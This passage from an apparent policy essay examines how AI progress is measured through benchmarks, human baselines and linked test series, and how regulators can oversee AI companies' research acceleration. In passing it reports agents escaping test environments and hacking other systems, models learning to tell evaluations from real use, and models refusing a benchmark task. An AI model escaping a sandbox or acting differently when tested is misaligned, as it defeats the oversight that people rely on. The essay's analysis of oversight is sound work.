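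Successive versions also need enough overlap. Educational testers use anchor tasks, which appear in both the old and new versions, and AI testers can add reference models that take both. The standard error of a score s on n tasks, measured in log-odds, is 1/√(ns(1 − s)). The standard error of the link between versions is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. If a reference model scores 70% on 100 old tasks and 30% on 100 new ones, this is 0.31. If testers wait until the model scores 97% on the old test, it doubles to 0.63. They therefore have to build the new version while the old one still separates models well.

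Testers need a fixed rule for choosing new tasks, as well as overlap between old and new suites. METR kept 155 of its 170 tasks in January's larger suite, but the new tasks still shifted its estimate of the doubling time.

Wrong answer keys do the most damage when models are very reliable. Kwa's note for METR calls for 300 varied tasks per length band to measure a 99% time horizon. That number makes statistical sense because a model with a true success rate of 99% has only a 5% chance of passing all 300, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time. But if 1% of the tasks were broken, they would produce three false failures, about as many as a 99% reliable model would produce by its own mistakes. The share of broken tasks therefore has to be far below 1%.

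Current benchmarks are far from that standard. Epoch AI originally estimated that about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems had errors, but it eventually corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Formal proofs are safer because a computer checks every step. FrontierMath Erdős accepts only formal proofs, which limits it to problems that people can state in a formal language. It may also fail a model that finds a correct argument but can't formalise it.

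Testers have to record the scaffold and budget precisely enough for others to use years later. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model $300 per problem, but they used GPT-5.6 Sol's prices for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had cost $545 to $572 each. One of its three solutions had cost $405 at the true prices, so they removed it from the score. They could make this correction because they had recorded tokens as well as dollars.

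The set must also be quick to run. Before Claude Opus 5.5 came out, METR (2026) had API access to it for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. A large set of week-long tasks would be hard to fit into that time.

Human baselines on long tasks are the most expensive requirement. The table shows the time needed for 300 tasks in a length band if four people attempt each one, as METR usually has them do. The costs use Jaffe and Sherburn's figure of $119 an hour for expert time.

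| Length of each task | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,200 | $0.14 million |
| 8 hours | 9,600 | $1.1 million |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 48,000 | $5.7 million |
| 160 hours (about a month) | 192,000 | $23 million |

The week-long band alone would take one person about 27 years, and testers would have to pay again whenever the tasks leaked.

Measuring a 50% horizon costs much less. With 30 tasks in a band, the standard error of a 50% success rate is 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to track a trend over several years. The week-long band would then cost about $570,000. A reference set for tracking progress is affordable, but one that could show whether a model can safely be left alone with a month's work would cost many times more.

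### MirrorCode

Some recent benchmarks try to avoid a ceiling altogether. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI built with METR, a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. According to Epoch AI, the model can read the documentation and run the original to see what it does. The new version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of them hidden. Testers can make the benchmark harder by choosing a larger program.

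Even so, models saturated many early tasks during development, according to Tom Adamczewski, who led the work and spoke about it on the Epoch AI podcast. METR staff have made the same observation. At launch, the best model scored 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex tasks. Adamczewski suggests that the method could extend to programs with tens of millions of lines, such as the Linux kernel, but Epoch would have to build those tasks and pay for the runs.

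MirrorCode has no measured human completion times. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would take 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild one program, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest results, models would need 11 months to get from 2-week to 17-week tasks. An estimate this wide can show that models do very long coding tasks, but is too imprecise to show whether progress sped up during the year.

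Three of the programs are private, but most are open source, so models have probably seen their original code in training. Epoch's checks suggest that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, but they can't rule out some effect.

The budget has already changed. In the original paper, most attempts had up to 1 billion tokens and no time limit, while the public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. One early run lasted 19 days, so the new limit would have cut it short. Epoch warns that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

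### FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems has no human ceiling, because mathematicians had tried and failed to solve its problems. Each of the 50 problems has its own checking program and asks for something that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a particular graph or polynomial. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) explains that mathematicians also rated the importance of each problem, so a single solution can be informative. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* lists the first problem that AI solved, a conjecture from a 2019 paper, as "Moderately Interesting".

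Epoch estimates that 10% to 40% of the test's problems have no solution of the required kind, so the highest possible score could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. If models stall at 65%, nobody will know whether they have solved every solvable problem or are failing some that can be solved. In July, Epoch removed two problems because their checking programs couldn't reliably recognise a correct solution.

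Epoch AI sells access to these programs to help pay for new problems, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A buyer could gain an advantage over its competitors by using the programs to train its models or to check thousands of attempts privately. In September, Epoch also changed its policy for problems that people and AI solve together. Counts from before and after the change are comparable only if Epoch applies the same rule to both.

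### TasteVal

TasteVal measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from them. The model being tested describes each experiment, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so the tested model's programming skill doesn't affect the result. Each attempt can use 40 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, and 120 hours overall. Human experts worked under the same limits and with the same coding model. The eight tasks are hidden, and each has a continuous score whose upper limit is far above the best human result.

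The main measure is the computing time the expert needs to reach a score, divided by the computing time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert takes 20 hours and the model 10, the model is twice as efficient. At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Most of the uncertainty comes from having only eight tasks, because a model's results often differ enormously from task to task. With more experts per task, the best human attempt would probably have been better and the ratio lower.

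Older and newer models are too far apart for one human standard to measure them all well. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with the closest of three references (GPT-4, Claude Opus 5 and the experts) and then link the references. GPT-4 needed a simpler scaffold than the newer models, so even this reference ran under slightly different conditions.

TasteVal depends heavily on Opus 4.8. If Anthropic withdraws it, its replacement could change everyone's results, including the experts'. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, so 24 new ones would cost about $220,000. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks. Leaving that task out made little difference this time, but the set of tasks attempted by every model would shrink if future models refused others.

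Even with all of this held constant, whether TasteVal shows acceleration depends on the measure. Efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months afterwards. The quality of the final result, on a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1, doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear break.

The trends in final scores and efficiency can describe the same progress. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a score. Raising the final score from 0.25 to 0.5 then equals 2.5 doublings of efficiency, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 equals 5. If final scores doubled at a steady rate, efficiency would therefore appear to accelerate. Real scores don't follow such a simple rule, so this may not explain the whole break. Efficiency is more useful for forecasting research because it shows how much hardware better judgment could replace, but it alone can't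 show that models' judgment began to improve faster.

TasteVal also doesn't have models choose their own research problems, and it gives them a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance.

### A maintained series or outcomes in the world

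Since every fixed test set breaks sooner or later, testers could maintain a series of sets. They would publish a new version before the old one saturates, run several models on both, and report how the two sets of scores correspond, with the error in that estimate. The science test GPQA lasted about two years, according to Burnham, so a series may not need a new version every few months.

Burnham suggests judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue. Even the $23 million for month-long tasks is about 0.02% of the $100 billion a year that Todd estimated for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Time is a bigger constraint, because a person can't finish a month-long task in a week, however much they are paid. Testers would have to start timing people on such tasks well before models could do them.

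The opposing view is that only outcomes in the world are stable. A proof of an important conjecture remains a proof, whatever happens to the benchmarks. Adamczewski says in the podcast that had he known in 2020 how well models would do on GPQA, he would have expected much larger economic effects than those that followed. Measuring outcomes avoids this gap between test scores and usefulness.

But an outcome usually happens only once. GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931, and no later model can be the first to do so. The date of a result like this shows when AI reached a certain level, but comparing rates of progress requires another problem of known difficulty. Developers also tend to announce their successes but not their failures, so outsiders often don't know how many problems a model tried or what the attempts cost. Other outcomes, such as revenue, change when people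 find new uses for the same model.

A linked series is therefore the better way to measure the pace of progress, and outcomes can help reveal drift in the links. If the series showed large gains for two years while models solved no more open problems on the same budget, testers would have good reason to suspect the links. Burnham expects future benchmarks to look more like case studies, in which testers try the same kind of messy, real project every few months. Such studies could serve as that check if testers also publish the projects that models failed.

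## What oversight can do when the evidence belongs to the companies

Even a well-maintained series of tests covers only the models that outsiders can run. But several decisions depend on unreleased models and how fast they are improving. Anthropic's safety policy calls for extra precautions once AI has doubled the pace of progress. Before each release, developers decide whether a new model is too dangerous to sell. Some members of the US Congress want a regulator that could limit how fast capabilities grow.

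To block a dangerous model, a regulator has to know what that model can do. Limiting capability growth requires different evidence. The regulator has to measure how much better each model is than the last on a scale with equal units, and nobody has such a scale.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to meeting the first condition.

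A doubling means one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline rate. Anthropic uses two baselines: the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must be likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

If METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration is right, Anthropic could have doubled its pace relative to the historical baseline but not relative to the other baseline.

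When Anthropic issued version 3.1 of the policy, it explained that the previous version could be read as referring to either a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities or a doubling of researchers' productivity. The policy now refers to the pace of progress. By Greenblatt's rough formula, researchers who work twice as fast speed up progress by only 46% if their computing power stays the same.

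METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is too uncertain to show whether that pace has doubled. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is 37% with the curve centred on METR's estimate and 56% with it centred on the middle of the interval. Neither percentage includes the uncertainty from METR's choice of method.

To tell a 1.9-fold speedup from a twofold one with 95% confidence, METR would need more than three years of data instead of one, even if it knew the earlier pace exactly. The error would have to be about six times smaller. If new models keep arriving at the same rate, the error in a trend line's slope shrinks with roughly the 1.5th power of the time it covers. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would make over six years' worth of progress while METR collected the data.

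### A doubling that Anthropic expects

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has to describe its risks to investors in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Zinner compares three versions of one paragraph in that filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that it had already missed one and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

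A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because the system card's is about that model alone and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

The policy reasonably counts expected progress, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the company has already done the research behind it. But METR could examine Anthropic's data on past acceleration, while the new declaration depends on forecasts. Anthropic redacted METR's discussion of its forecasts for future models, and did not tell investors which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Without those details, outsiders can't later check whether Anthropic was right.

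According to Zinner, Anthropic plans to respond by recording its critical AI development work and using AI to look for threats from insiders, including AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own.

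### Late alarms and false alarms

Whether Anthropic was right to declare the threshold met before it had proof depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that progress has doubled, L the cost of a late alarm and F the cost of a false one. Raising the alarm is the better choice if

p > F / (F + L)

If a late alarm does four times as much harm as a false one, a 20% chance of a doubling is enough to justify raising the alarm, and both 37% and 56% are well above that. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the chance must be more than 50%, and METR's interval doesn't show whether it is.

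The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Keeping records of what AI agents do is cheap, and it is useful even if progress is only 1.5 times as fast as before. Stopping a major training run is expensive and may let a competitor take the lead. A company could therefore start the cheap measures while the probability of a large speed-up is still low, and wait for stronger evidence before taking the expensive ones. Whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2 would then matter much less.

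A delay in raising the alarm matters more when progress is faster. If the pace of progress doubles and a company notices six months late, it has already made a year's worth of progress at the old pace without the extra precautions.

False alarms also do lasting harm, because people may ignore the next alarm and the company has a reason to weaken the rule, which nothing prevents it from doing. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an insider's personal views, points out that Anthropic has always been able to revise the policy and has always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers don't make similar ones.

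### When a company's word is worth believing

Outsiders who can't fully check a company's claim can still judge how far to trust it. They can check the parts that are public, ask what the company would lose if it were wrong, look for other witnesses, and consider whether the claim helps or hurts the company.

Anthropic's declaration that its AI is speeding up its research is good news to its investors, though it also seems to work against the company by inviting restrictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the company's core business plan. Anthropic told investors that without this it would lose to rivals. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a caution from the news site TechCrunch that the filing was both disclosure and marketing.

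In August, Anthropic had the opposite incentive, because describing the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2" kept the company below its own threshold. Its public estimates could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the audience. Its most believable statement is probably its admission that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration, because that neither impresses investors nor reassures regulators.

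The warnings of disaster in Anthropic's S-1 are weaker evidence than they look. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Few companies would say this in an advertisement, but in the risk section of a securities filing it protects the company. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over important facts that a company misstated or left out, so omitting a risk is much more dangerous for a company than listing an unnecessary one.

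The threat of a lawsuit is also a limited check on accuracy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* includes the standard notice that the SEC has not judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. Investors would have to sue after losing money, and they would struggle to prove that a vague forecast was false when Anthropic made it.

California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, penalizes false statements more directly. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at the $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue that Mowshowitz reports.

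METR is the most useful second source. Mowshowitz notes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was not trying to confirm what it already believed. But METR used Anthropic's own records, and any mistake in them would have misled both organizations. METR also acknowledges that AI companies give it access and free tokens. Employees are another possible source, and Anthropic has a policy for staff to report breaches of its safety rules without retaliation.

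### Rules in force and rules in draft

Governments are starting to demand more than voluntary testimony. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI) is a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

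The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and ask for access to the source code. It can also fine a developer for refusing access or supplying misleading information. Under Article 101, the fine can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

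*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals on advanced AI from members of the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Evidence it would obtain | Does it need a unit of capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors' findings | No, for checks of internal controls |
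| EU AI Act | In force | Documents, model access and source code | No; training compute helps decide which models face the strictest duties |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Published safety frameworks, and confidential summaries of risks from internal use | No; it covers models above a set amount of training compute |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Government evaluations | No, but it needs a test for danger |
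| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Evaluations before the government approves a release | No, but it needs a test for danger |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Reports from government evaluators inside companies | Yes, for limits on the growth of capabilities |

A rule that takes effect when a model is released comes too late to control research acceleration, because developers use new models in their own research before they sell them. The EU may have the same problem. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission's powers may not cover the unreleased models that matter most for acceleration.

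The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would be well placed to fill this gap, because they could watch models do ordinary work inside the company. Tests alone may not be enough. Girit, Hariharan and Shor report in METR's *Notes*, a page of research updates, that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their behaviour from tests of their ability, often because the setting looks fake.

The draft's proposed limits on capability growth would be much harder to apply. A cap of, say, 14 ECI points a year would depend on which benchmarks Epoch included and how it refitted the scores. It would also reverse the usual incentive, since developers would benefit from low scores. They could get them without cheating, because a model such as GPT-6 Astra can score much lower at low reasoning effort. The regulator would therefore have to control elicitation as well as the test.

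Most of the draft's measures would also take 18 months to start. If progress is now twice as fast as it was, AI would advance as much in that time as it used to in three years.

### Measuring what people can still check

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies could report. To track how much research AI does, they could report metrics such as the number of human researchers, how those researchers spend their time, and how the company divides its computing power. To track how much control people keep, they could report metrics such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what it has permission to do, and how often it tries to subvert its instructions.

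Chan and colleagues are interested in the "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can grow at a company even if nobody knows whether the company's progress has doubled. For example, Anthropic's engineers now each produce about eight times as much code as they used to. If they spent the same number of hours reviewing code as before, without help from AI, they would have about one-eighth as much time for each line.

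None of the metrics is reliable alone. For example, one metric is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computer chips, instead of people. A company that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on researchers has a capital share of 80%. If it doubles its computing budget and keeps the same staff, the share rises to 89%, even if AI does none of the research. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together. If AI made more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more faults in its work, that would be a serious warning.

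To protect commercial secrets, they suggest that governments collect some of the figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. This offers less protection when few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. An average can also hide how fast the fastest company is moving. For example, METR's estimate of the acceleration was 1.9 for Anthropic but 1.4 with models from all developers.

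### Redactions and the companies' case for secrecy

Many proposals for oversight rely on outside auditors, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers first need open evidence to develop auditing methods. Unlike financial auditors, who can apply established accounting rules, auditors of AI companies have no settled method for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standard safety claims that anyone could show to be false. The White House accord's timetable has much the same weakness, since it calls for auditors to be hired before the standards are due.

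METR has published a proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks, the danger that people could no longer stop or correct advanced AI. Its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed from AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Anthropic's declaration in November gave policymakers an expectation rather than facts of this kind.

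The companies have a serious argument against openness. If Anthropic published how its researchers use AI, which training methods helped most and where the remaining bottlenecks are, competitors, including any with weaker safeguards, could copy the approach. Disclosure could then spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to guard against. A competitor could learn even from a bare forecast that an approach works and is worth the money.

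This argument applies more strongly to publishing methods than to publishing results. OpenAI already publishes its agents' success rates by type of task, and apparently doesn't think this gives away its lead. The argument also applies less strongly to showing evidence to a regulator in confidence, although every additional reader makes a leak more likely.

Taking away companies' right to redact audit reports would stop them from deciding what the public learns. But as long as access is voluntary, a company could respond by showing auditors less. Anthropic might not have shown METR its data at all without the right to redact the report. An audit without redaction rights therefore needs a law that compels access. The auditor could then give the full report to a regulator, which could decide what to withhold from the public.

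California's law lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents it requires them to publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the original text for five years. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would be quicker. A subpoena could produce the unredacted report, but a single set of documents would not let Congress track the pace of progress from year to year.

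Companies could also publish their evidence after a delay. Anthropic could give its forecasts to METR now and publish them once the models they cover have been on sale for six months. This wouldn't help anyone decide what to do today, but it would make the next forecast easier to judge. If Anthropic had expected progress to be 2.5 times as fast and it turned out to be 1.3 times, readers would know to discount its next declaration. Some secrets stay valuable for longer than others, so a company could keep asking for more time unless it had agreed to a date in advance.

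The most radical proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the group's plan for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. Roughly speaking, anyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. Every company's methods would be disclosed, so none would fall behind by being the only one to disclose. But everyone would also get everyone else's best ideas, so the plan depends on governments being willing to ban dangerous research once they can see it.

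### Limiting computing power

Regulators could limit the computing power a company uses for research without measuring capability, because they can count chips and the hours the chips run. The EU and California already use training compute to help decide which models their strictest rules cover.

By Greenblatt's formula, a company whose pace had doubled would have to cut its research computing by nearly four-fifths to return to its old pace, if it did nothing else to slow its researchers. The formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a small cut would have little effect.

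Anthropic has already tried a different kind of limit. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's filing that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which the AI Futures Project estimates will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

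Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. An auditor could check this from the company's usage records without knowing how capable the model is.

A limit on research computing would be harder to enforce because a company can use the same chips to serve customers, test safeguards or develop a stronger model, and it could label its work to suit the rule. Auditors would need internal records showing how the company divides its computing power. METR had planned to check this before Anthropic dropped that part of the investigation.

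A fixed limit would also become weaker as methods improve. If better methods double what researchers can get from each chip every year, a regulator would have to halve the limit every year to keep its effect the same. The regulator would need to know how fast methods are improving to set the right rate, and METR's estimates of that are among the evidence Anthropic redacted.
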